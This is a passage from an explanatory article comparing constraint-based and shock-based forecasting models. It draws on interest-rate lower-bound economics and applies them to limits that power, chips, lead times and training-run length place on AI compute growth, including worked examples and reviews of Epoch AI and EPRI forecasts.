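A penalty function lets the variable exceed the limit but imposes a penalty that rises steeply as it does. Binning and Maih consider smooth approximations suitable for soft limits, which people can exceed if they pay. For example, a data centre that has used up its grid connection but can run expensive gas generators has a soft limit. For hard limits, Guerrieri and Iacoviello object that the solution depends on the size and shape of the penalty and sometimes exceeds the limit. They also tried replacing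 the corner at the limit with a polynomial, but the more closely it fitted the corner, the more widely it oscillated further away.

Economists can also use a production function in which one input partly makes up for another. A common form, here with equal weights on power P and chips N, is:

Y = (½P^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the amount of computing. The number ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, and economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose P, N and Y all start at 1, and power then stays fixed while the number of chips grows:

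| Elasticity σ | Y with 10 times the chips | Y with unlimited chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (min formula) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |

Below an elasticity of 1, fixed power still puts a ceiling on computing, though a higher one than in the min formula. At 1 or above there is no ceiling, because enough extra chips can make up for any shortage of power. Past data may do little to show which row is right, because the rows differ only when one input falls behind the other. If power and chips have always grown in step, every value of σ fits equally well, since Y equals P whenever P equals N.

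Smoothing is most misleading when the limit is hard and the forecaster wants to know when growth will stop. Earlier growth gives no sign of a hard limit, so a logistic curve fitted to it may put the ceiling far too high or infer one from a random dip. Smoothing works better for text, where the limit is soft, and it can also suit totals. If a thousand data centres reach hard power limits at different times, their combined growth slows gradually even though each one stops growing abruptly. Swarbrick makes the related point that a single firm may cut its investment to zero while total investment never comes close to zero, so a model of the total alone would miss the limit.

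### No solution, or several

With the corner left in, the equations may have no solution or more than one. Suppose the ceiling on compute is 100, and each extra unit in use raises demand by 1.5 units because it attracts new customers:

use = min(100, 1.5 × use − 30)

- If the ceiling is slack, use equals demand, which gives 60. That is below 100, so this solution is valid.
- If the ceiling binds, use is 100 and demand is 120. Demand exceeds the ceiling, so this solution is valid too.

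The model gives two forecasts and no reason to prefer either. With 60 in place of 30, the slack equations give 120, which is over the ceiling, and the binding equations give demand of 90, which is too low for the ceiling to bind. Neither set works, so the model gives no forecast. Ascari and Mavroeidis (2020), in *The unbearable lightness of equilibria in a low interest rate environment*, show the same thing with a one-line model of interest rates.

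The trouble arises because each unit in use raises demand by 1.5 units. If it raised demand by only half a unit, there would be exactly one solution whatever constant the forecaster chose. A theorem that Gourieroux, Laffont and Monfort published in 1980 covers the general case. It uses the determinant, a single number calculated from a set of linear equations. If the determinants for all combinations of slack and binding constraints have the same sign, the model has exactly one solution for every possible disturbance. Otherwise, for some disturbances it has none or more than one. In the compute example the determinant is 1 when the ceiling binds and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when it is slack, so the signs differ. With a feedback of 0.5, the determinants would be 1 and 0.5, which have the same sign.

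The theorem also requires the two sets of equations to agree at the point where the model switches. The min formula always meets this requirement, because demand equals the ceiling there, but a modeller who estimates the two sets separately can easily violate it. Duffy and colleagues give the example of government spending that affects unemployment differently above and below a threshold unemployment rate. For some amounts of spending, the high-unemployment equation gives a rate below the threshold and the low-unemployment equation gives one above it, so neither can apply.

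Mavroeidis's condition for his own model is a version of the same test. It depends only on effects within the same period, so a forecaster can avoid the problem by adding a delay. If this year's demand depends on last year's use, demand is already known when the model compares it with the ceiling, and there is only one solution. A delay is also realistic for many compute forecasts, since it takes time to win customers and build data centres.

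A delay doesn't help if people act on what they expect. Suppose chip buyers need 90 chips and supply is 100, but buyers who fear a shortage order 20% extra. Orders are 90 if nobody expects a shortage and 108 if everybody does, so either belief turns out to be correct. In a standard model of the American economy, Swarbrick found two solutions for the same set of disturbances. The interest rate spent a couple of quarters at its floor in one solution, and more than three years there with a very deep recession in the other.

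Holden (2022), in *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to dynamic models with occasionally binding constraints*, works out when models with expectations have a single solution that eventually leaves the limit. Models in which the central bank responds to inflation in the usual way generally have several such solutions, and the extra ones involve long, severe recessions. If the bank instead targets a set path for the price level, there is only one. Ascari and Mavroeidis, who allow for uncertainty about the future, find that models failing the determinant test have a solution only if the disturbances are small enough. In that case, the models tend to have a great many solutions, up to 2ᵏ if the disturbances can take k different values (1,024 for ten values).

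OccBin stops at the first guess that passes its check, although Guerrieri and Iacoviello warn that other guesses might pass too. Swarbrick prefers a program based on Holden's work, which holds the variable at its limit by adding shocks whose sizes the program calculates. This program can prove that no solution exists within a given horizon, and it can search for further solutions if it finds one. By default it looks for the solution in which the variable is at its limit for the shortest time. Swarbrick thinks that a modeller may reasonably dismiss some solutions as far-fetched, such as one that keeps the interest rate at zero for 100 quarters, but that ignoring the alternatives altogether is the least desirable option.

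## When do the two methods give different forecasts?

A forecaster can always choose a shock that reproduces a constraint model's figures for the years of a shortage. The two methods may still give different forecasts for the years that follow, and they respond differently if demand grows faster or slower than expected.

### One power shortage in two models

In this invented example, data centres' demand for power starts at 10 gigawatts (GW) and doubles every year. The ceiling, which is the power they can get, starts at 30 GW and grows by 30% a year. In year 5, a large block of new supply also multiplies the ceiling by six. Demand in year t is 10·2ᵗ, and the ceiling is 30·1.3ᵗ up to year 4 and 180·1.3ᵗ from year 5.

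The constraint model takes the lower of the two numbers each year. The shock model has no ceiling. Its forecaster expects a shortage in years 3 and 4, lowers growth in those years just enough to match the constraint model, and then lets power use go back to doubling.

| Year | Demand (GW) | Ceiling (GW) | Constraint model (GW) | Shock model (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 39 | 20 | 20 |
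| 2 | 40 | 50.7 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| 4 | 160 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| 5 | 320 | 668 | 320 | 171 |
| 6 | 640 | 869 | 640 | 343 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 1,130 | 1,130 | 685 |

In year 5 the ceiling is above demand again, so use in the constraint model returns to its unconstrained trend. This return is called catch-up. The shock model resumes doubling each year from 85.7 GW and never returns to that trend. By year 6 it is at 343 GW, 0.9 years of growth behind the constraint model's 640 GW.

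The constraint model also predicts a second shortage, in year 7. When demand doubles each year and supply grows by 30%, a sixfold increase in supply postpones the next shortage by only ln 6 / ln(2/1.3), or 4.2 years. The shock model does not slow growth at that point unless the forecaster enters another shock. Without one, its forecast crosses the ceiling soon after year 8 and reaches 2,742 GW in year 9, when only 1,909 GW are available.

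A forecaster who expects a full recovery can get closer to the constraint model by entering a two-year shock, with a loss of 18% in year 3, 46% in year 4 and none afterwards. This version matches the constraint model up to year 6, but it gives 1,280 GW in year 7 because it still has no ceiling.

The constraint model also relies on the forecaster's judgement. Its equations don't generate the new supply in year 5, so the forecaster has to enter the date and size of the jump. If the new supply comes a year late, forecast use in year 5 drops from 320 GW to 111 GW but stays at 640 GW in year 6.

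### Does unmet demand wait?

Catch-up on this scale is unrealistic. Power use rises by 234 GW in year 5, after rising by 20 GW the year before. A large data centre has a two-year lead time, so much of the new power would go unused unless developers had started building well before it arrived.

The forecaster can limit the speed of construction. If use can grow by at most 2.5-fold a year, it reaches 214 GW in year 5 and 536 GW in year 6, then hits the ceiling at 1,130 GW by year 7. In that case, the second shortage begins before use has caught up from the first. If use can at most double each year, the constraint model gives 171, 343 and 685 GW for those three years, the same as the shock model.

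The example also assumes that demand keeps doubling during the shortage as if every customer were being served, which may not hold. Pasaogullari (2015), in *Forecasts from Reduced-form Models under the Zero-Lower-Bound Constraint*, objects to a similar assumption in some interest rate models, which let the shadow rate (the rate without the floor) develop as though the floor did not exist. He argues that investment depends on the interest rate people actually face, so in his own model the actual rate determines what happens next.

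In the equivalent case for data centres, next year's demand depends on this year's actual use, because a company that can't serve new customers earns less and has less money to expand. If demand each year is twice the previous year's use, the constraint model again gives 171, 343 and 685 GW. But the ceiling still applies, so this version predicts a second shortage in year 9 and limits use to 1,909 GW, where the shock model gives 2,742 GW.

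A built-in ceiling leads to catch-up only if demand persists through the shortage and suppliers can build fast enough to meet it afterwards. Long waiting lists and unspent construction budgets would be evidence for catch-up, while cancelled orders and customers who have found substitutes would be evidence against it.

### Faster and slower demand

If demand triples each year instead of doubling, it reaches 270 and 810 GW in years 3 and 4, but the constraint model still gives 65.9 and 85.7 GW because no more power is available. A shock model that keeps the same percentage losses gives 222 and 434 GW, which is 3.4 and 5.1 times the ceiling. A shock model that instead keeps the same growth rates for those two years gives 148 and 193 GW, still more than twice the ceiling.

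The shock also comes at the wrong time. With demand tripling, the shortage starts in year 2, when demand is 90 GW and the ceiling is 50.7 GW. The shock model has no shortage that year because its forecaster put the shock in years 3 and 4.

Slower demand causes the opposite error. These are the figures for year 4, when the ceiling is 85.7 GW:

| Yearly growth in demand | Demand (GW) | Constraint model (GW) | Shock model, same percentage loss (GW) |
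|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 50.6 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| 2-fold | 160 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| 3-fold | 810 | 85.7 | 434 |

If demand grows 1.5-fold a year, there is no shortage in year 4, but the shock model still removes 46% of use.

While the ceiling binds, a constraint model's forecast of use doesn't depend on demand. If the forecaster overestimates demand by 10%, the forecast for a slack year is 10% too high and the forecast for a year of shortage doesn't change. Errors in the ceiling affect the forecast only in years of shortage. It therefore makes sense to study demand when the ceiling is far off, and to study power stations and grid connections when it is close. During a shortage, demand still affects how many customers go without, how high prices rise and how long it lasts. In a shock model, every error in demand carries through to the forecast in every year.

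### Averaging over possible futures

Forecasters rarely know how fast demand will grow. If growth of 1.5-fold, 2-fold and 3-fold a year are equally likely, the constraint model gives 50.6, 85.7 and 85.7 GW for year 4, an average of 74 GW. A forecaster who averages demand first gets 340 GW, then caps it at the ceiling of 85.7 GW, which is 16% too high. This forecast is too high because slow growth can leave use below the ceiling, but fast growth can't push it above.

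The shock model gives 27.1, 85.7 and 434 GW for the same three futures. Its average is 182 GW, more than twice the power available.

Uncertainty about the ceiling restores some of the upper tail. If the ceiling is equally likely to be 20% higher or 20% lower than expected, the best outcome rises from 85.7 to 103 GW. The average stays at 74 GW because, in this example, the ceiling binds in the same cases at either level.

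Pasaogullari uses the same reasoning for interest rates near zero. He splits the possible futures into those in which the floor binds and those in which it is slack. For a ceiling, the formula is:

average use = P(slack) × average use when slack + P(binds) × ceiling

Suppose the ceiling is 100, and demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. In half of the futures, the ceiling holds use at 100. In the other half, use averages 84, so the overall average is 92. If expected demand is only 80, there is still a 16% chance that demand will exceed the ceiling, which lowers average use from 80 to 78.3. A ceiling can therefore affect the forecast even when expected demand is below it.

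The calculation gets harder for later periods if a shortage in one period affects the next. Each period's limit may or may not bind, so the number of possible cases doubles every period and reaches about a trillion after 40 quarters. Pasaogullari keeps track of the most recent periods and merges the older cases. In his example, tracking two past periods gave a good approximation and took about 2% of the time of a simulation with a million random draws. Tracking four took more than twice as long as the simulation. The approximation was less accurate when the effects of a disturbance faded slowly. For a small model of compute, it is simpler to simulate a few thousand random futures and apply the ceiling in each.

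A lopsided range for power may not mean a lopsided range for everything that depends on power. Binning and Maih (2016), in *Forecast uncertainty in the neighborhood of the effective lower bound*, found an example of this with interest rates. They started a small model of the American economy in late 2008, applied four large falls in consumer demand, and added 2,000 random sequences of further disturbances. The floor on interest rates made their range lopsided, but the ranges for inflation and output stayed almost symmetric when the central bank normally changed its rate very gradually.

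If the bank normally moved its rate faster, the range for inflation became clearly lopsided, though less so when prices were more rigid. The range for output also became lopsided in a version where households responded less to interest rates once the rate was at its floor. A limit's effect on other variables depended on how much the economy's behavior changed when the limit was binding. Similarly, a power ceiling might not make the range for AI companies' revenue lopsided if the companies can earn almost as much by raising prices when power is short.

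### Shocks that the model sizes itself

Every constraint model of a common type can also be written as a model with shocks, so the two methods are not the opposites that the power example may suggest. Holden proves this for models that are linear apart from the limit, when the people in them know what is coming. His method replaces the limit with added shocks whose sizes are calculated within the model. The program that Swarbrick prefers is based on this method.

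For a ceiling, the equation is:

use = q − M·y

Here q is the path of use without a limit, and y lists the amounts to remove in each year. M is a table of knock-on effects, in which each column shows how removing one unit in a given year lowers use in every year. The shocks in y have to meet these conditions:

- No shock is negative, so the limit can only lower use.
- Use never exceeds the ceiling.
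- The shock is zero in any year with spare capacity.

In the original power example, a shortage in one year does not affect demand in the next, so each shock equals the unmet demand. The shocks are 14.1 GW in year 3, 74.3 GW in year 4, zero in years 5 and 6, and about 150 GW in year 7. Subtracting them from demand gives exactly the constraint model's forecast.

If next year's demand is instead twice this year's use, removing 1 GW in year 3 also removes 2 GW in year 4 and 4 GW in year 5. The shocks are 14.1 GW in year 3 and 46.1 GW in year 4. The year 4 figure is 160 − 2 × 14.1 − 46.1 = 85.7 GW. The year 5 figure is 320 − 4 × 14.1 − 2 × 46.1, or about 171 GW, as before.

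M can also include effects of later shocks on earlier years. For example, if buyers foresee a shortage and order early, a shock in year 4 changes use in year 3. Holden calls the shocks "endogenous news" because people in the model learn in advance that the limit will keep the variable from going where it otherwise would. When the limit comes from people's own choices, such as how much to borrow, the added shock equals the shadow price.

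Holden proves that each solution in which the limit eventually stops binding corresponds to one such set of shocks, and notes that the method extends to limits that bind in the long run.

Holden's condition for a single solution is a test on M. Roughly, it requires that the shocks push use in the intended direction. M passes the test in both versions of the power example. The earlier compute model with two solutions fails it, because removing 20 units in that model raises use from 60 to 100.

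Which method a model uses depends on whether its shock responds to the state of the model, not on whether its description uses the word "shock". In Holden's method, the shock for year 4 rises from 74.3 to 724 GW if demand triples each year, and falls to zero if demand grows 1.5-fold. A forecaster who enters 74.3 GW by hand gets the same central forecast, but the shock stays at 74.3 GW whatever happens to demand.

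The two methods give exactly the same forecast only for a single known path. Holden and Paetz (2012) had already used added shocks to impose limits in *Efficient simulation of DSGE models with inequality constraints*, and Binning and Maih tested a related version on their range of forecasts. This version made the ranges for inflation and output much more lopsided than their preferred method of switching between regimes did. When the central bank moved its rate faster, the ranges became less lopsided under this version but more lopsided under the other methods.

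Binning and Maih suspect that some of this is an artefact. The added shocks change the forecaster's original distribution of shocks, and some of them may push the economy in the wrong direction. The results were also very sensitive to how far ahead people in the model could foresee the shocks. Their results are consistent with Holden's theorem, but they are a reason to check a range of forecasts with more than one method, especially when the model depends heavily on expectations.

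### Calculated and fixed durations

In the power example, the constraint model is right by construction. Real data are a harder test, and the interest-rate floor provides one. Lindé, Maih and Wouters (2018), in *Estimation of Operational Macromodels at the Zero Lower Bound*, estimated a large model of the American economy on data up to 2016 and treated the floor in three ways:

- The model ignores the floor.
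- The model calculates how long the rate will stay at zero from the state of the economy, using added shocks (an endogenous duration).
- The economy enters and leaves the floor at random, with fixed probabilities (an exogenous duration).

They repeated the exercise with a related model that includes unemployment. The numbers below are log marginal likelihoods, which measure how well each version fits the data after allowing for its flexibility. Numbers closer to zero are better.

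| Treatment of the floor | Main model | Model with unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | −1,290.5 | −1,269.5 |
| Endogenous duration | −1,242.7 | −1,232.2 |
| Exogenous duration | −1,248.1 | −1,234.4 |

Including the floor improves the fit by 35 to 48 points, whether the duration is endogenous or exogenous. The endogenous duration fits better by 5.4 points in the main model and 2.2 in the other. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so these leads correspond to odds of roughly 220 to 1 and 9 to 1. Even in the main model, about nine-tenths of the improvement comes from including the floor.

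The comparison also wasn't quite like for like. In a preliminary draft with the same title and somewhat different figures, Lindé, Maih and Wouters (2017) described the assumptions behind each version. The one with an endogenous duration assumed that the central bank would keep rates low for longer to make up for the time at the floor, which helped to stabilise the economy. The other version lacked this assumption, and when they let government spending respond to the recession in it, its deficit shrank from 10.4 points to 1.9.

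The data contain only one long period at the floor, so a fixed probability of leaving it is easy to fit but hard to estimate reliably. This probability was 15% a quarter in the draft, which means an expected stay of 6.7 quarters, and 32% in the 2018 version, which means about three quarters. The rate actually stayed near zero for seven years. A fixed probability also implies the same expected remaining time on every date, whether the recession has just begun or is almost over. The endogenous duration changed with the economy and reached 10 quarters in early 2009.

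This affects how strongly the economy reacts to further bad news. In the draft's version with an endogenous duration, an ordinary-sized rise in the risk premium (the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets) reduced output by less than 0.25% in normal times. With the rate at its floor, the same rise reduced output by almost 1.5% in late 2008 and almost 2% in early 2009. With fixed probabilities, the response differs between normal times and the floor, but it doesn't depend on how long the rate is likely to stay at the floor.

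Despite their similar fit, the versions produced very different forecasts. Starting from early 2009, the draft's version with an exogenous duration predicted that output could be as much as 15% below its potential in 2011. With an endogenous duration, the forecast was much more optimistic and similar to that of the model with no floor. Lindé and colleagues conclude that forecasts are very sensitive to the treatment of the floor. Fit to past data would have given a forecaster only a weak reason to choose one version over the other, even though the choice made a large difference to the forecast.

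Much of the optimism came from an assumption like the one about waiting customers. Central banks usually change rates gradually, starting from the previous quarter's rate. At the floor, the previous quarter's rate could mean the actual rate of zero or a shadow rate far below it. If the bank starts from the shadow rate, it takes longer to raise rates again, and people who expect this spend more. In the draft, starting from the shadow rate fitted the data better by 12.6 points with the rest of the method unchanged. Starting from the actual rate fitted worse than ignoring the floor, but it gave a wider, more pessimistic range in late 2008, which included the weak recovery that followed.

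### When a limit and a decision overlap

The endogenous durations differed from those implied by financial market prices. According to Lindé and colleagues, their model predicted a long stay at the floor in 2009 and early 2010 and a quicker exit afterwards, while market prices implied the longest expected stays only from late 2011 to 2012.

Policy probably explains part of the difference. Jones (2017), in *Unanticipated Shocks and Forward Guidance at the ZLB*, separates the time at the floor that economic conditions required from the time the Federal Reserve added by promising to keep rates low. He estimates how long people expected the rate to stay at zero, then runs the estimated shocks through a model with the floor to find how long it would have stayed there without a promise. He attributes the extra time to policy. Between mid-2011 and the start of 2013, he finds that policy lengthened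 the expected time at zero by between three months and a year.

A longer stay at the interest-rate floor can have opposite effects, depending on its cause. If a deeper recession prolongs the stay, the central bank can't give the economy the help it needs, whereas a promise to keep rates low encourages spending. Jones estimates that without the promises, output would have fallen a further 2.5% and investment a further 7% or so. A model with only the floor would have missed the effect of the promises, and one that treated the whole stay as a single outside event would have failed to separate the two effects.

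A power forecast can combine a limit and a decision in the same way if the forecaster applies the shock to the ceiling rather than to power use. Suppose a government blocks new grid connections and cuts the power available to data centres by 40% in one year of the original example. If the cut comes in year 1, the ceiling falls from 39 to 23.4 GW, which is still above demand of 20 GW, so use doesn't change. If it comes in year 3, the ceiling falls from 65.9 to 39.5 GW, and use falls by the full 26.4 GW because data centres were using all the available power. A forecaster who took 40% off use would wrongly predict a loss of 8 GW in year 1.

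## How are power and chip limits put into compute forecasts?

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, treats power, chips, training data and communication speed as limits on training compute. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, and six more years at that rate would lead to runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each resource would allow in 2030 to find the tightest limit. The inputs are now more than two years old, but the method is still a good example of a constraint model.

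### The tightest limit in 2030

These are the 80% confidence intervals for three of the resources (the interval for training data is even wider):

| Resource | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power spread over many sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power ranges assume that one developer could get 1 to 5 GW at a single campus, or 2 to 45 GW across many.

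Epoch AI measured the chip supply in H100s, the leading AI chip of 2024. A training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would take six months on about 16 million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate was that one developer could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training by 2030, enough for 9×10²⁹ FLOP.

Latency is the time chips take to finish a step and pass the results to one another. Chips process training data in batches, one per step, and must finish each batch before starting the next. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little benefit. A bigger model takes longer to process each batch and needs more batches, so at some scale training can't finish in time, however many chips are used.

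Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power likely to be the first limit reached and chips the second. It expected such a run to need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not try to determine whether anyone would pay for the run.

### Demand of 6 GW and supply of 8 GW

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s, each of which needs about 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included. That comes to 27 megawatts. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it would need:

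- Chips would do 4 times as much calculation per watt.
- Developers would switch to less precise numbers, which doubles efficiency again.
- Runs would last 3 times as long, spreading the work over more days.

Together these give a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Power demand therefore rises by a factor of 5,000 / 24, or about 200, to roughly 6 GW.

Epoch AI estimated that American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, which would grow by 15% a year to about 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The largest developer might hold 33% of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives about 8 GW for that run.

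The central estimate of supply was thus only a third larger than demand. It was also sensitive to its assumptions, because the 30 GW is the difference between two much larger numbers. The same calculation would leave about 3 GW for the largest run if data centre capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, and about 24 GW if it grew by 25%.

Power supply in this model doesn't respond to demand. Epoch AI deliberately limited it to what utilities and analysts were already forecasting, even though it found that developers could afford more. Paying for new gas power stations would raise their hardware costs by only about 20%, or perhaps 40% by 2030. The obstacle was time, because new transmission lines typically take about ten years and the average wait to connect a new power station to the grid had reached five.

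### Minimums and maximums

An appendix to the report explains how the limits fit together. For power, the rule is:

largest run = max(single campus, min(power across sites, bandwidth between sites))

A run spread over many sites needs both power and fast links between them, so its largest possible size is the minimum of what power and bandwidth allow. A developer will choose a single campus or many sites, whichever allows the larger run, so the overall limit is the maximum of the two options' limits. Bandwidth turned out to matter little, since it would allow runs of 3×10²⁹ to 2×10³¹ FLOP.

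The chip calculation also takes the lower of two figures. Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow by 30 to 100% a year, in line with advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and capped it at the number of chips the available silicon wafers could yield. The cap made no significant difference by 2030, so the wafer constraint is slack in this model.

Every input is uncertain, so the model uses ranges of values. Taking the minimum of uncertain limits gives a lower answer than taking the minimum of their central estimates. If two limits have the same median and are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one falls below that median. If they always move together, the chance is 50%. Epoch AI assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data centre power and growth in chip production, since heavy investment in one would probably go with heavy investment in the other. A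 correlation of that size between the two limits would make the chance about two-thirds.

Another correlation, between power growth and training length, seems to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI reasoned that developers short of power would train for longer to compensate. Slow power growth would then go with long runs, so the correlation should be negative, but the appendix lists it as +0.5. A positive value pairs scarce power with short runs, which makes the range of possible training runs wider than the reasoning implies.

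### A test of one year

The report compares demand and supply in 2030 and concludes that the historical trend could continue uninterrupted until then. A comparison for that year alone can't rule out an earlier interruption. In the previous section's power example, there was a shortage in years 3 and 4, but demand was below the ceiling in year 6.

Epoch AI's central figures can also be used to calculate a path over time. The table below assumes that demand and supply grow at steady rates from 2024, and it rounds the 2030 figures less than the report does.

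| Year | Power the largest run needs (GW) | Power one run can get (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 2028 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 2029 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 2030 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| 2031 | 13.7 | 11.2 |

The report's conclusion holds on these numbers, because power demand stays below the available supply through 2030. But demand reaches that limit in 2031, one year after the test. If training runs stopped getting longer, demand in 2030 would be about 17 GW, which would already reach the limit that year.

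Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute has also risen, to fivefold a year. Starting from Grok 4, growth at that rate would reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029 and about eight times that by mid-2030. The mid-2030 figure is still within the 2024 range for power, but near the top.

### Lead times that grow with scale

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2025) put time into the model directly. They argue that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because a mistake would cost too much. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see how much money the resulting AI products make, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the last because larger amounts of compute require slower kinds of construction:

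| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

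From these figures, Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the lead time by about a year. In 2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with the longer lead times.

The article gives no equation, but one extra year per tenfold increase can't explain a five-year delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, so it would add only about 1.8 years. The delays have to accumulate from one round to the next, as Edelman and Ho say they do. For example, if the first tenfold step includes a two-year wait for results and the next a three-year wait, the waits add about 4.5 years in total, which is close to the five-year delay. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years without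 any waits. Adding the waits lowers growth to 1.6-fold a year in the first step and 1.5-fold in the next.

In this model, compute grows more slowly the larger it already is. Growth slows gradually, and compute doesn't catch up later because nothing lifts the limit. The model differs from a shock because the forecaster doesn't enter a date for the slowdown, and from the ceiling in the min formula because it has no separate supply forecast to cap demand. If demand grows faster than expected, developers reach the long lead times sooner, so the slowdown also comes sooner.

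Edelman and Ho give several reasons why the effect might be weaker. Investors may find ways to judge returns before a product is on sale, such as better benchmarks. Lead times can also shrink: xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when projects of that size typically take about two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, governments could pay for a crash programme, and automation might speed up construction. But the effect could also be stronger, because the table may leave out bottlenecks such as the time it takes to train enough construction workers.

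Near its end, the article says that lead times might grow by only 4 months for each tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate elsewhere is about a year. If the total delay shrinks in proportion, 8 months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2033 and 4 months in about 2032. The size of the slowdown is therefore much less certain than its direction.

The model covers all of a company's compute, only part of which goes to training. Edelman and Ho expected that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies devoted a larger share of their compute to training.

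The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year. These figures are evidence against an early slowdown but only weak evidence about 2030, because lead times are two or three years and sites that open in 2026 reflect decisions from 2023 and 2024.

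### How long can a training run last?

Many frontier training runs last around 100 days, and runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that they will not go beyond a year under current conditions.

The limit exists because chips and algorithms keep improving. Suppose a developer wants to finish on a certain date and is stuck with the technology available on the day the run begins. A longer run gets more days of computing but starts with worse technology. If technology improves by a factor of G each year, the effective compute from a run of L years is proportional to:

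L / Gᴸ

With threefold improvement a year, a six-month run scores 0.29, a one-year run 0.33 and a two-year run 0.22. The best length is 1 / ln G years, where G is the yearly improvement factor. Faster progress therefore lowers the limit on run length, from about 11 months with threefold improvement to less than 7 months with sixfold.

Epoch AI fitted one trend to the actual training compute of frontier models and another to the compute that the same hardware could have supplied in a full year. Actual compute grew 4.8-fold a year, while the one-year maximum grew 3.2-fold. When the two trends meet, training runs last a full year and stop getting longer, so compute growth falls from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year unless developers add hardware faster.

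The central estimate for that date is March 2029. The page gives two 90% intervals for it, one from 2026 to 2036 and the other from February 2028 to November 2030. On the same two trends, a nine-month limit would instead bind in about mid-2028, and a three-year limit in 2031.

Adding hardware faster would also be difficult. The computing power behind frontier training runs was already growing 2.4-fold a year, while the world's stock of Nvidia chips was growing 2.3-fold, so these runs were taking a growing share of that stock.

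This limit is not yet binding. A forecaster who extends the 4.8-fold trend beyond 2029 implicitly assumes either that training runs will last longer than a year or that hardware will be built up faster. The change would probably be more gradual than two crossing lines suggest, because competition may lead developers to keep runs well under a year.

### Power demand without a ceiling

EPRI, a research institute for the American electricity industry, wrote a forecast of power demand with Epoch AI in August 2025. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) gives a path from year to year and bases it on one equation for growth rates:

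power growth = compute growth / (run length growth × efficiency growth)

If compute grows fourfold a year, while runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient, power demand grows by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3 a year. EPRI expected run length to grow by only 10 to 20% a year through 2030, because long runs were becoming less attractive. It assumed efficiency would improve by 33 to 52% a year and compute would keep growing about 4.2-fold a year. Under these assumptions, power for the largest run grows 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year, from around 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030.

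The limit on run length slowed compute growth in the previous forecast, but in EPRI's it makes power grow faster, because compute growth is fixed in advance and developers must fit the same calculation into fewer days. Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the work that developers might accept slower compute growth instead. For that reason, the forecast also includes a simple extrapolation of past growth in power, at 2.2-fold a year.

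EPRI's model forecasts demand for power but sets no ceiling on supply. EPRI states that it is unclear how many gigawatts training runs could get, and that the report does not model these constraints in detail. Epoch AI had expected one developer to have 8 GW in 2030, which falls inside EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW, so power would limit training in some of EPRI's possible futures but not in others.

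If power does bind, the equation has to run the other way:

compute growth = power growth × run length growth × efficiency growth

Epoch AI's 2024 figures imply that power capacity for AI in the United States grows by about 47% a year. With training runs getting 15% longer and hardware 42% more efficient each year, compute could grow about 2.4-fold a year if a developer's share of the power stayed the same. More efficient chips save power in the version where it is plentiful, but developers use them to do more training in the version where it is scarce. EPRI makes the same point about its own model, though it took existing plans for large data centres as some evidence that power would not limit training in the short term.

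### Newer estimates of supply

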